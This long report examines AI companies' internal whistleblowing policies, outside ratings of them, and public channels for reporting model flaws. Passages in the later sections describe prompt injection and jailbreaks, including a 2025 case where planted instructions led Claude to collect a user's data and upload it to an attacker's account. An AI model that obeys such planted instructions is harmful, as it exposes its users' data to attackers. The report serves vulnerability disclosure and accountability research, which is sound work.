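The board receives quarterly updates on reports, including those that Anthropic couldn't substantiate, so managers can't keep a complaint from the board simply by deciding that it had no merit. Still, if someone files a report the day after an update, the board may not hear about it for three months. The exception is a confirmed breach involving a material safety risk, which Anthropic must report to the board promptly, but the investigators decide what counts as confirmed.

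The reporting clause leaves out Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company who elect some of its directors. Since April 2026 the trustees have had a right to regular briefings on Anthropic's risk assessments and can request an outside review of them. But the RSP gives them no right to see reports of breaches, although they have less reason than anyone in management to want a quarter without any.

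Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements in a way that could stop employees, former employees or job candidates from publicly raising safety concerns about the company. Anyone who signs an agreement with a non-disparagement clause may disclose that the clause exists. The public dispute at OpenAI in 2024 began with agreements that lacked this protection. The promise lets staff raise safety concerns publicly if the channel fails, although it doesn't allow them to disclose confidential information.

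### Asking is not reporting

The revised policy lets staff talk informally about a possible breach before they decide whether to report it. An informal conversation doesn't count as a report, so it doesn't start an investigation.

This is sensible because many worries about compliance turn out to be misunderstandings, and people may ask more freely if a question doesn't open a case against a colleague. The employee who described the channel in 2024 said they would normally start with a message in the company's internal chat. James Ball, a journalist who has worked with many whistleblowers, writes in Transformer that they usually raise concerns informally, often several times, before trying an official channel.

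Ball's observation also shows a danger that people may believe they have reported something when, under the policy, they have only talked about it. Suppose the engineer asks someone in compliance whether pasted test results might break the RSP, and the answer is "That sounds odd, leave it with me." She thinks the company is looking into it, but nobody has to investigate, and the board's quarterly update needn't include her question because those updates cover reports. If nobody does investigate, she may not find out until the model ships.

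Anthropic could remove most of this risk if whoever takes the question ended the conversation by asking whether she wants to make a report, then sent her a short note recording her answer. It could also count informal questions separately from reports. If there were twenty questions and no reports in a quarter, staff might be getting good answers or might be too nervous to go further, and someone could then ask them which.

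### The RSP decides what counts as a breach

The channel covers breaches of the RSP, so Anthropic can widen or narrow its scope by revising the RSP, without changing the reporting policy. The rewritten RSP of 24 February 2026 widened the scope in some ways and narrowed it in others.

In the first RSP, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls "not hard commitments". Someone who correctly thinks the company's protections fall short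 of the industry recommendations could therefore still have no breach to report.

Anthropic also made new promises that staff can hold it to. Every three to six months, it must publish a Risk Report assessing the dangers its models pose. If its case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that competitors' models create anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. Going ahead without their approval would be a clear breach that only insiders would probably see.

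It is harder to say whether the skipped weapons test breached the RSP. Anthropic publishes a system card, a document describing a model's abilities and test results, with each new model family, but it doesn't publish a Risk Report with each release. If the new model is only slightly more capable than the last one, old numbers in its system card may not break any definite commitment in the RSP. The same numbers in a Risk Report would be much easier to call a breach, since Anthropic must document its test results there. The engineer would have to know that the RSP treats the two documents differently, or ask someone.

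In February, Anthropic promised to share the full text of its Risk Reports with all staff who held regular security clearance. Since July, it has promised the full text to at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted version to the rest. Anthropic says some information is too sensitive to share so widely as the company grows, which is reasonable. But the RSP also relies on employees who have read the full text to object if the public version leaves out something important, and the July change shrinks that group. The clause on reporting breaches did not change between February and July.

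Other dangers fall outside the RSP. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for California's law and other regulations, which also covers cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Anthropic says staff can use an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services and a forum for suggesting safety improvements, but it describes only the RSP channel as anonymous. Other internal policies cover legal violations and misconduct unrelated to the RSP. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published these policies, including its broader Safety and Compliance policy, so outsiders can't tell whether an engineer who reported a skipped cybersecurity test would get the same protection as one who reported a breach of the RSP.

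### Who tests the hotline

In December, Anthropic promised to check compliance with its reporting policy through "ongoing monitoring, and both internal and external reviews". AIWI called this the first public commitment of its kind by a frontier AI company, but had no details of what Anthropic would measure or how the reviews would work. Under the revised policy, the Integrity and Compliance team must also test the hotline periodically.

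That could be a useful duty, but the policy doesn't define the test. Someone might just load the page, as the employee did in 2024, or submit a report and see whether a case manager answers it. They might also ask for the RSO to be bypassed and check who could open the file, which is the only one of these tests that would cover February's most important change. The duty applies to the hotline, but it isn't clear that anyone has to test the email address.

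"Periodically" sets no minimum frequency, so Anthropic could test the hotline every week or every two years and still comply. It hasn't published any test results or said when it last ran a test.

The larger weakness is that the Integrity and Compliance team also runs the hotline. Anthropic's advertisement for someone to lead the team, *Head of Integrity & Compliance*, describes Integrity as a new organisation. It brings together compliance and risk management outside security. Its staff are well placed to test the hotline often because they know how it should work and can fix faults the same day. But they would struggle to notice their own slow answers or misjudged reports, and they have a reason not to look very hard. In an honest test, the case manager wouldn't know that the report was a test, which is difficult to arrange when the tester is on the same team.

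### Whether outsiders could test it

The public copy of the policy blanks out the email address for reports and the name of the hotline supplier. Anthropic has a case for this, because publishing the address could attract spam, and a fraudster who knew the supplier could build a convincing copy of the reporting site to trick staff into identifying themselves. AIWI had named the supplier in December, but the name alone isn't enough to find Anthropic's reporting page.

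An outsider therefore can't even check whether the hotline is working unless Anthropic, or someone inside it, shares the details. An outside test needs the company's cooperation, so Anthropic would know that a test was coming, although not necessarily when. The missing details could also hinder real reporters. A former employee who has lost access to internal pages can't find the address in the public copy. An outside research partner can't either, although AIWI read the December policy as probably covering partners and organisations that test Anthropic's models. Members of the public have separate routes for reporting flaws, including an email address that Anthropic publishes.

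The RSP provides for two kinds of outside review, and neither clearly fills the gap. The first covers Risk Reports. Reviewers assess whether a report contains enough information, whether its reasoning is sound and whether its redactions are fair. They also say where they disagree with it and how Anthropic could reduce the risks, but they aren't asked to assess the reporting channel. The RSP requires such a review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or if the report covers a model that can automate AI research to a very high degree and the public version leaves out important information. Reviewers may publish concerns about how Anthropic treats them during a review, but they have no duty to ask what staff have reported.

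The second kind is more promising. Anthropic must hire a third party about once a year to check whether it kept the RSP's main procedural commitments. Running a process for reporting breaches is arguably one of them, so the reviewer could ask to see the quarterly updates to the board, the dates of the hotline tests and a sample of closed cases. But Anthropic hasn't said which commitments count as "main", and the RSP doesn't require it to publish the result. The review also covers only procedure, so a reviewer could confirm that the hotline exists and that the board received four updates without checking whether any investigation reached the right answer.

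These rules may have changed again. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks companies' published policies, captured a newer version of Anthropic's RSP page on 21 October 2026, though the change could be just a small edit.

### AIWI's assessment

In its first response, published on 18 December 2025, AIWI welcomed the policy but called it partial. It said Anthropic was the first frontier company to publish such a policy without pressure from regulators or a scandal. That is a little generous, since California's requirement for anonymous channels took effect two weeks later and AIWI itself had been campaigning since July for companies to publish their policies. Still, four of the six large developers AIWI was following had published nothing or only fragments.

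AIWI had three questions. It was confused about how the RSP policy fitted with Anthropic's unpublished policies and wanted to know. It asked on what legal basis Anthropic described internal reports about RSP breaches as protected from retaliation. The legal basis matters because a company's promise is usually harder to enforce than a legal right, and an employee who confuses the two may take a risk she otherwise wouldn't. It also asked exactly which partners and other non-employees the policy covered. AIWI promised an in-depth evaluation using a framework from the anti-corruption group Transparency International, but neither that evaluation nor a public reply from Anthropic seems to have appeared. Anthropic hadn't yet revised its policy when AIWI ranked OpenAI's first in January 2026.

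AIWI reports that whistleblowers had first reported internally in 95% of the retaliation cases that the Securities and Exchange Commission documented, compared with a rough base rate of 75% among the commission's successful whistleblower cases in 2021. The two figures cover different groups, so the gap doesn't measure how much riskier internal reporting is, but it is a reason for Anthropic to provide evidence that it keeps its promise not to retaliate.

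AIWI mainly wants what it calls Level 2 transparency, which means regularly publishing how many people use a channel and what happens to their reports. It suggests tracking the share of reports that are anonymous, how often reporters suffer retaliation and how satisfied they are with the process. Anthropic already has to prepare quarterly updates for its board, so it should have some of these numbers. If the channel receives only a few reports a year, publishing detailed figures could help colleagues guess who reported. Publishing the date and result of the last hotline test would not carry that risk.

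### Breaches that Anthropic has disclosed

Anthropic doesn't appear to have disclosed any RSP breach reported through the channel. According to AIWI, the company informally shared some information about the channel's use during a review of the RSP with METR, but it hasn't committed to publishing such information regularly.

In October 2024, a year after adopting the RSP, Anthropic disclosed shortfalls that it said it had found in its own review. It had finished one round of model tests three days late and had left some basic prompting techniques out of others, which could have made the models look less capable than they were. It had also replaced some of the tests named in the policy without updating the text, and in one area it hadn't designed tests to show the safety margin the policy called for. Anthropic judged that these shortfalls posed minimal risk and said it needed to get better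 at tracking its own compliance.

These disclosures count in Anthropic's favour, since nobody outside would have noticed a three-day delay. They provide little evidence about the reporting channel, which already existed when Anthropic did the review. Perhaps no employee had noticed the missing techniques, or several had and mentioned it to a colleague. Or someone may have filed a report that led to the review, though Anthropic's account doesn't suggest it.

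The lack of disclosed reports since then is equally hard to interpret. Even when Anthropic confirms that a reported breach created a material safety risk, the RSP requires it to tell only the board and lets it decide whether to tell the public.

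## Outside ratings of companies' whistleblowing policies

Outsiders usually have only documents from which to judge a company's whistleblowing channel. AIWI and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, have both published ratings based on such documents. Neither organization sends test reports or examines closed cases, so their ratings are a reasonable test of how much an audit can learn from documents alone.

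### Three levels of disclosure

AIWI launched its "Publish Your Policies" campaign in July 2025, at a National Whistleblower Day event on Capitol Hill. According to AIWI's launch post, *AI Companies*, more than 30 organisations and experts backed the campaign, including Transparency International and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig. OpenAI had already published its policy, but Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Mistral had not.

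On its campaign page, AIWI sorts companies into three levels. A company at Level 0 discloses only that it has a policy, perhaps with a contact address and a general promise not to retaliate. At Level 1, it publishes the policy in enough detail for outsiders to see who is protected, who investigates and how long an answer should take. At Level 2, it also publishes the evidence AIWI wants from Anthropic about how the policy is used and its outcomes, which can include the share of people who left the company after making a report. AIWI wants this evidence to include regular reviews, ideally by an outside auditor, and offers companies free help finding one. It asks every company to reach at least Level 1.

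The levels measure openness and nothing else. A company could reach Level 2 by publishing figures that show unhappy whistleblowers and frequent retaliation.

In late June 2026, AIWI's table placed OpenAI at Level 1 and the other five companies it covers at Level 0, with none at Level 2. Anthropic's Level 0 rating is odd because it had published its policy on RSP breaches six months earlier. AIWI may not have updated the table, or it may have decided that the policy wasn't enough, since it had called the text partial and Anthropic keeps a broader whistleblowing policy internal. Level 1 isn't a strict checklist. AIWI's examples of what it requires include a clear statement that the policy creates enforceable rights, yet OpenAI is at Level 1 even though AIWI found no binding language behind OpenAI's promise not to retaliate.

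### What each company lets outsiders read

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) covers nine companies. When the Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and Mistral had not published a full whistleblowing policy.

| Company | What outsiders can read |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its full policy |
| Anthropic | Its policy on RSP breaches, but not its general one |
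| Google DeepMind | Google's code of conduct, which lists channels and forbids retaliation |
| Meta | A summary in its code of conduct, a harassment policy and a link to its hotline |
| xAI | A statement that staff can warn government agencies about imminent threats to public safety |
| Mistral | A statement that it has a formal policy and an anonymous channel |
| Alibaba Cloud | A code of ethics that sends reports to the compliance officer |
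| DeepSeek and Z.ai | Nothing |

Google disagrees with its rating. In the Future of Life Institute's late 2025 survey for the previous edition, Google DeepMind said it had a public policy, linked to the code of conduct, and added that several internal policies also cover whistleblowing. The Institute counted this as having no public policy, which seems right, because an employee can't tell from the code what those internal policies promise. AIWI also cites an evaluation of more than 70 companies' whistleblowing systems in the Netherlands that put Google among the bottom three.

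Meta told the Future of Life Institute that it was developing a procedure for staff to report breaches of its AI safety framework and dangers that could be catastrophic for the public. Staff could report confidentially or anonymously, and every report would eventually reach an internal governance team, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. If the Chief AI Officer is also responsible for releasing models on time, they would have a conflict of interest when handling reports that could delay a release.

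Microsoft appears in neither rating. The Institute mentions it, along with Volkswagen and Siemens, as an example of a large company that is open about its whistleblowing system.

### How the Index turns answers into grades

The Future of Life Institute's survey has 35 questions, 16 of them about whistleblowing. The Institute asks companies who can receive a report, with options that include human resources, the legal department, board members, ombudspersons and regulators. In the 2025 answers, which the Institute published in full, xAI named managers, human resources, the legal department and government authorities, but no board member or independent third party. The Institute also asks whether former staff and contractors have fewer rights than current employees. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both said former staff had fewer channels. OpenAI gave the example that people who have left no longer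 have a human resources representative.

The Institute combines the answers with public documents and scores each policy from 0 to 10 on 29 items. The items cover channels, protection of reporters, investigations, oversight of the whole system, and AI safety, and most come from international standards and the EU's whistleblowing directive. A company gets 0 for any item on which the Institute finds no information.

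These scores go to a panel of seven outside experts, who also read about each company's legal structure and its history with whistleblowers. The panellists assigned to governance and accountability weigh this evidence as they like and give each company a single letter grade for the whole subject, with no separate grade for whistleblowing.

### Testing the scores

The scores are most useful for finding what companies have not promised. In July 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all scored 0 for a right to appeal the outcome of an investigation. All nine companies scored 0 for measuring how well their channels work and for having an outside body certify them.

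But a company can also score 0 for something it has promised to do. Anthropic scored 0 for regular third-party audit and certification even though it has committed to external reviews of compliance with its policy. The Institute may reasonably have wanted evidence that a review had taken place, but then Anthropic's 0 means something different from Mistral's. Anthropic also scored 0 for a separate channel for reports about senior executives, although its policy requires that reports about the Responsible Scaling Officer go to recipients who include a board member.

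OpenAI, by contrast, got undeserved credit. It scored 10 each for acknowledging reports within seven days and giving feedback within three months, although its deadlines apply only to reports of misconduct. AIWI gave it the same credit.

The agreement between AIWI and the Institute is weak confirmation because the two have close ties. AIWI supported the Institute's research on policy quality, and the Institute backs AIWI's campaign. Stuart Russell and Encode also back the campaign, and both Russell and Encode's founder sit on the grading panel. These ties do not suggest bad faith, but they do mean the two ratings are likely to miss the same things.

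A bigger problem is that a company's unverified answers can score as well as a published policy. Google DeepMind scored 5.6 overall in July 2026 and OpenAI scored 5.4, although only OpenAI's policy is public. Google lost points on accessibility, but that is one of 29 items. The Future of Life Institute admits it can't check companies' claims and has to assume they are true.

The Institute may not have applied even this rule consistently. In the 2025 survey, Google DeepMind appears to have chosen the strictest deadlines available, with acknowledgement within seven days and a final outcome within 90. In July 2026, the company scored 0 for acknowledgement and 2 for feedback. The Institute doesn't explain the difference.

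Neither rating includes a step that would reveal that a hotline had stopped working. If Meta's hotline had stopped taking calls in March 2026, Meta would still have scored 10 in July for offering several ways to report, because its code of conduct would still have linked to the hotline. AIWI acknowledges this limit on its campaign page, where it lists ways a good policy can fail in practice, such as underfunded investigations and managers who ignore the procedure.

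### What changed between 2025 and 2026

The Future of Life Institute released two editions of its AI Safety Index in 2025. The July edition rated seven companies (Hardin, 2025, *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review*). The Institute found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy at that time. The December edition, *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (Future of Life Institute, 2025), rated eight companies. The table compares the December governance grades with those of July 2026.

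| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Policy score, July 2026 | What happened in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | B | 5.7 | Published its policy on RSP breaches |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 5.4 | Published a longer policy; fired an executive who had opposed a product launch |
| Google DeepMind | C- | C- | 5.6 | Reported no changes |
| Meta | D | D+ | 4.7 | Answered the survey, which it hadn't done in 2025 |
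| xAI | D | F | 1.0 | Didn't answer the survey |
| Alibaba Cloud | D+ | D- | 0.5 | Nothing new on whistleblowing |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.0 | Nothing new on whistleblowing |
| Z.ai | D | F | 0.0 | Nothing new on whistleblowing |
| Mistral | Not rated | F | 0.5 | Joined the Index |

Only the first two rows clearly reflect something a company did about its channel. Anthropic had told the Institute in 2025 that it expected to share more soon, and it did so that December. OpenAI introduced deadlines and extended protection to research collaborators, suppliers and people who help whistleblowers. Its grade fell anyway. The panel thought OpenAI's record didn't match its policy, and cited the executive's disputed dismissal. A reader who looked only at the grade would conclude that OpenAI's policy had got worse.

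Meta's rise is probably due in large part to its having answered the raters' questions. Companies get zeros for questions they don't answer, so a company can improve its score by describing a policy it has had for years. Panellists marked Meta down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who wrote a memoir about the company. An emergency arbitration ruling exposes her to a fine of $50,000 for each breach.

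xAI's fall is no evidence that its channel deteriorated. The Institute had no new answers from xAI, so it reused the old ones. They were poor to begin with: xAI had said that its policy explicitly covered only violations of the law, set no deadlines and named no specific forms of retaliation that it prohibited.

DeepSeek's and Z.ai's grades each fell by a full letter, although the Institute had found no whistleblowing policy at either company in either edition. The panellists disagreed about whether to give companies credit for having no reported cases of retaliation, and the panel gained a new member between editions, so the grades of companies near the bottom may depend on who is on the panel.

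The 2026 survey also let companies skip the whistleblowing section by answering "no changes since last year", as Google DeepMind and Z.ai both did. This option saves time, and Google's answer may well be accurate about the wording of its policies. But the Institute carried the old answers forward without requiring anyone at Google to re-examine the channel.

Even so, the survey gets companies to put promises in writing that staff can later hold them to. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Institute, told Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*) that it was already influencing discussions inside companies. He is not a neutral judge, but five of the nine companies did answer. Mistral objected to Axios that the Index penalises companies whose models anyone can download and modify. That may be a fair complaint about some of the other grades, but it has no bearing on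 whether people can read a whistleblowing policy before they join Mistral.

### The argument over publishing

The companies have said very little about why they keep their whistleblowing policies private. In 2025 xAI selected the survey option for a private policy and left the space for its reasons blank. The Future of Life Institute noted that Google DeepMind and Meta gave no reason either. In 2026 Meta filled in the space, but wrote only that all its personnel can read the policy and that its code of conduct summarises it.

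AIWI argues that companies lose nothing by publishing their whistleblowing policies, because these contain procedures and legal guarantees rather than trade secrets. This is persuasive with regard to competition. OpenAI has published 13 pages without any visible harm to its business, and companies such as the chip-equipment maker ASML and the bank ABN Amro publish theirs too. A company's lawyers may worry instead that a public promise is easier to quote in court. AIWI doesn't address this risk, which its request for enforceable rights would increase. But if a company fears being held to its promise not to retaliate, its staff have good reason to want to see the text.

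The best argument for publishing whistleblowing policies is that employees can then read them at home on their own phones without anyone at work knowing. Staff can usually read the policies on the intranet, but some are afraid to be seen looking. One insider told AIWI that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly", and a former insider said that managers automatically heard when someone took training on internal whistleblowing. AIWI doesn't say how many people it interviewed, so we can't tell from these remarks how common the fear is.

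### Whether anyone publishes outcomes

None of the nine companies publishes how many reports it receives, how long it takes to close them or what share it substantiates. Companies in other industries do publish such figures. According to AIWI, a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies found that 54% published statistics about whistleblowing cases, mostly in their annual reports.

Companies may fear that a high number of reports would look bad. AIWI points to a 2020 study from George Washington University that covered nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American firms. Firms with more reports tended to face fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. This is a correlation, and well-run firms may simply attract more reports, but it gives boards some reason not to treat a rising count as a scandal.

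A single total of reports for the whole company wouldn't help much with AI safety, though. At a company the size of Google, three reports about skipped model tests would be lost among complaints about expenses and harassment unless the company counted AI safety reports separately.

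## Reports from outsiders: a test in 2024 and later surveys

Anyone can test a public channel for flaw reports without the company's help, because companies expect strangers to use it. But only one person seems to have tested such channels across many AI companies, in February 2024. Researchers have since compared companies' policies and reporting forms, which helps explain why reports get lost, but they didn't measure how often companies answer.

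### The test reports of February 2024

The test checked promises that AI companies had made to two governments. In the United States, companies had committed to reward people who responsibly disclosed unsafe model behaviour, or to add their AI systems to existing bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting weaknesses. In the UK, each company wrote its own commitments. The British government wanted security researchers to be able to report vulnerabilities without legal risk, and a clear public process for reporting flaws in the models themselves. It said it was crucial that these processes worked.

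A researcher writing in a personal capacity reviewed the processes of 16 companies, counting Google and Google DeepMind separately. The researcher sent test reports to see whether the processes worked and scored each company out of 20. The scores covered ordinary cybersecurity vulnerabilities and "model vulnerabilities", which include jailbreaks, bias, potential for misuse and prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions an attacker has planted in its input.

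| Score out of 20 | Companies |
|---|---|
| 20 | Google, NVIDIA |
| 18 | Google DeepMind, Microsoft |
| 16 | Inflection |
| 14 | Meta |
| 13 | Anthropic |
| 12 | Cohere, OpenAI |
| 9 | Salesforce |
| 6 | Adobe, Amazon |
| 5 | IBM, Palantir |
| 4 | Scale AI |
| 1 | Stability AI |

A company that listed an email address and replied to messages would have scored 17, enough for fifth place and more than 12 of the 16 companies scored. Only three points depended on doing more than that, so the low scores must mostly reflect addresses that were hard to find, messages that got no proper reply, or both. By contrast, the researcher found every company's press address within minutes.

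Companies did much better on cybersecurity than on model vulnerabilities, and those that handled both through one procedure scored higher. The researcher suggested that companies had more practice with their cybersecurity processes or took them more seriously. NVIDIA stood out for having a clear contact point for model vulnerabilities, and Google for offering bounties for them.

Despite its perfect score, Google excluded jailbreaks and help with misuse from its bounty, as did Microsoft and Meta, according to Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*. The article, published about a year after the companies made their White House commitment, said all three bounties technically met it.

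Nobody appears to have repeated the test. Other researchers later scored the companies that made the White House commitments, but they relied on public information up to the end of 2024. The February 2024 scores therefore reflect only how one person's messages fared at one time, and they can't show whether any channel has since improved or got worse. OpenAI and Anthropic have both opened new routes since then, so a repeat test would now need a different list of addresses.

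### What 264 companies say they accept

In a much larger survey, *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 AI vendors' policies for handling vulnerability reports. They first posted the paper in September 2025 and revised it in January 2026.

They took the companies from product lists in nine AI categories compiled by Gartner, a market research firm. The companies include OpenAI and Google, as well as makers of data tools and of apps built on other companies' models. For each company, they searched the main bug bounty platforms, the web, and a collection of security.txt files, in which websites explain how to report a vulnerability. They then checked the company's own site.

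They found no channel at 96 companies, or 36%. They may have missed some channels, but they point out that someone with a flaw to report would probably miss those too. Another 40% paid for reports, and 16% accepted them without paying. The remaining 21 companies offered little more than a contact address.

The 36% figure is not representative of the companies that build the most capable models. Only 8% of model providers had no channel, compared with 68% of companies selling data science and machine learning platforms. At a model provider, the more likely problem is that the channel doesn't accept reports of the flaw in question.

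Only 48 companies, or 18%, mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies. About half of model providers did. The table shows how often policies explicitly accepted or excluded some of the flaws they mentioned.

| Flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Improper access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (stealing a model or its parameters) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
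| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (made-up answers) | 1 | 6 |

Companies were most willing to accept flaws that break a traditional security rule, such as one customer reading another's data. As reasons for excluding others, eight said there was no demonstrable impact on security, seven that the model was behaving as expected, and five that the problem couldn't be reproduced reliably. Google said it rejected jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and may be impossible to fix completely. The first reason makes sense for a security team protecting customers' accounts, but a jailbreak that gets a model to explain how to make a weapon endangers people outside the session.

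Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the publicly reported incidents that Piao and colleagues linked to these companies, but only 5% of companies accepted reports of such problems. The comparison is rough because the incident database relies heavily on news coverage and may miss technical attacks that companies fix quietly.

A company may accept reports of AI flaws even if its policy doesn't mention AI. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, had no AI terms in its policy but had still patched a flaw that let an attacker run code through prompt injection. However, someone reporting a flaw can't know in advance whether a company with such a policy will accept the report.

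Piao and colleagues measured change over time only in the text of the policies. They compared archived versions of the policies that mentioned AI and found 205 AI-related changes between December 2018 and August 2025. In the first, Tripadvisor excluded its AI product. Seven companies made such changes in 2023, and at least 20 in 2024, often to accept AI flaws for the first time.

So the written policies have improved by covering more, but a company that accepts more kinds of report without hiring more people to read them could easily become slower to answer. Of the policies that mentioned AI, 65% gave a timeline for responding, compared with 31% of the others. Piao and colleagues didn't check whether companies met these timelines.

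### Why a flaw in a model goes to the wrong team

Suppose a chemist finds that a certain way of phrasing questions gets a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent. She wants to tell the company, and the easiest place to report a problem is its security page.

Security staff usually sort reports by what an attacker could break into, take or damage. They can then send the fault to an engineer to fix in the code. The chemist hasn't broken into anything, and there may be no faulty line of code to change. The company might have to retrain the model or add a filter that catches such questions, which is probably another team's job. If the list of exclusions includes jailbreaks, the person doing triage can close her report without breaking any rules.

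Piao and colleagues offer a deliberately crude version of this division, in which software engineers receive ordinary bugs and data scientists receive AI ones. They also point out that an app may run on another company's model. A researcher who finds a flaw in the app may not know whose model it is and may report it to the app's maker, who can't repair the model and would have to forward the report to the company that can.

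Some flaws are the responsibility of both teams. In October 2025 the security researcher Rehberger showed that planted instructions could make Anthropic's Claude collect a user's data and upload it to an attacker's account. The model misbehaved, as in a jailbreak, but the result was stolen data. He reported the flaw on 25 October through HackerOne, the bug bounty platform that Anthropic uses.

According to his record, Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, the ticket was closed an hour later as out of scope because Anthropic's programme treated the flaw as a model safety issue. He disagreed and published his findings. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic then told him such flaws were in scope. TechRadar's *Claude can be tricked into sending your private company data to hackers* quotes his later update, in which he wrote that Anthropic had confirmed that the report should not have been closed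 and blamed a "process hiccup" that it would work on.

One case can't show how often this happens at Anthropic, and the company did correct the mistake. But this report would look like a success on a chart of response times. To catch the error, a tester would have to know in advance which team should receive the report, then check that it got there. Anthropic also made the correction only after Rehberger went public, which is worrying because a less persistent researcher might have accepted the first answer.

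### Where outsiders can send reports

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all divide outside reports by type. The table lists their main public routes in 2026, based on Anthropic's own list, last updated in July, and three outside accounts: the forum post *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026), and Longpre, Zhu and colleagues' *FLARE-AI* (2026).

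| Company | Route | What it accepts | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security bounty | Security vulnerabilities | Runs on the Bugcrowd platform |
| OpenAI | Safety bounty | Agents that cause material harm, for example after prompt injection | Flaw must be reproducible at least half the time |
| OpenAI | Biology bounty | Universal jailbreaks of one model | By application, with a non-disclosure agreement; lasts about three months |
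| OpenAI | Content form | Harmful content | Not anonymous |
| Anthropic | Security form and bounty | Security vulnerabilities | Runs on HackerOne |
| Anthropic | User-safety inbox | Jailbreaks and other safety issues | Report must have enough detail to reproduce the problem |
| Anthropic | Jailbreak bounty | Universal jailbreaks that reveal dangerous biological information | By application or invitation, with a non-disclosure agreement |
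| Anthropic | Cyber jailbreak programme | Jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 that help with cyberattacks | Open to anyone; unpaid |
| Google | AI bounty | Harmful actions by AI, data leaks and model theft | Excludes jailbreaks and hallucinations |
| Google | Feedback button and legal form | Individual responses | No guarantee of action |

A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful questions, so companies treat it as more serious than a trick that extracts one bad answer.

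OpenAI's safety bounty covers some of the model flaws that its 2024 programme left out, but it still excludes reports that a model merely produced forbidden content. According to the forum post, OpenAI had rewarded six reports since the safety bounty opened in July 2025, and the average payment over the latest three months was $250, the minimum. The most likely reason, according to the post, is that OpenAI's systems are already fairly robust, but it is also possible that too few people know about the programme or that OpenAI is judging reports harshly. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without knowing how many reports OpenAI rejected and why.

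Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* invites anyone to send jailbreaks to its user-safety inbox, but at least one version of its HackerOne policy gives a different Anthropic address for these reports. This would do no harm if someone read both inboxes. Sending a test message to each could show whether anyone does.

Barton-Cooper manages research at MATS, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many developers before release. They argue that people outside the bounty programmes have nowhere safe to report a jailbreak involving chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. That claim seems too strong for Anthropic, whose inbox is open to everyone. But they also say that, in their experience, getting a jailbreak to the right team has required personally messaging someone they knew there. If the inbox works mainly for people who know someone at the company, most outsiders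 don't really have a way to report.

They also tried the feedback tools in Google's products. They could mark an answer as unsafe, but they received no acknowledgement and could not track the report. They could report a particular response but not explain the method that produced it, and Google would need that explanation to block the method. Google argues that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, so a disclosure programme isn't the right answer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples.

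This result and Google's 20 out of 20 come from checks of different things, so comparing them doesn't show that Google's channel has got worse. The 2024 score covered all Google's processes for both kinds of vulnerability, while Barton-Cooper and Gleave were trying to report jailbreaks through the product. Google's bounty already excluded jailbreaks in 2024.

The bounties that do pay for universal jailbreaks also restrict what participants can disclose. Anthropic's bars them from revealing jailbreaks without the company's consent, even after the jailbreaks have been fixed, and OpenAI's non-disclosure agreement covers all prompts, answers and findings. Some secrecy is justified because publishing a working jailbreak before it is fixed could help someone build a weapon. But the same rules may also stop a researcher from warning a second company whose model has the same weakness.

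Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 avoids this. Researchers don't have to sign a non-disclosure agreement, can tell other affected companies, and can publish once they agree the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains the difference, because the US government had reportedly suspended access to Fable 5 within days of its launch over its cyber abilities. Whatever Anthropic's motives were, the programme's existence weakens the case for permanent secrecy elsewhere.

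### Sending one report to many companies

A researcher whose jailbreak works on several models has to find each company's reporting channel and fill in each form. As a result, many researchers report nothing or tell only one developer, according to Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025). Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that notifying a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

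Companies could themselves pass reports on to other developers. Anthropic said in *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities*, which set out its approach for the UK government, that it was piloting a process with other AI labs for telling one another about significant risks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has since arranged an information-sharing agreement among its members, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want it made public how much the agreement is used. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share flaw reports with competitors, though private sharing would be hard for outsiders to see.

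Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security bodies and public databases of AI failures. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025, including people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They found five problems:

- **Finding a channel.** Many AI researchers didn't know that OpenAI's and Anthropic's routes existed, or which one applied to their flaw. Only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports.
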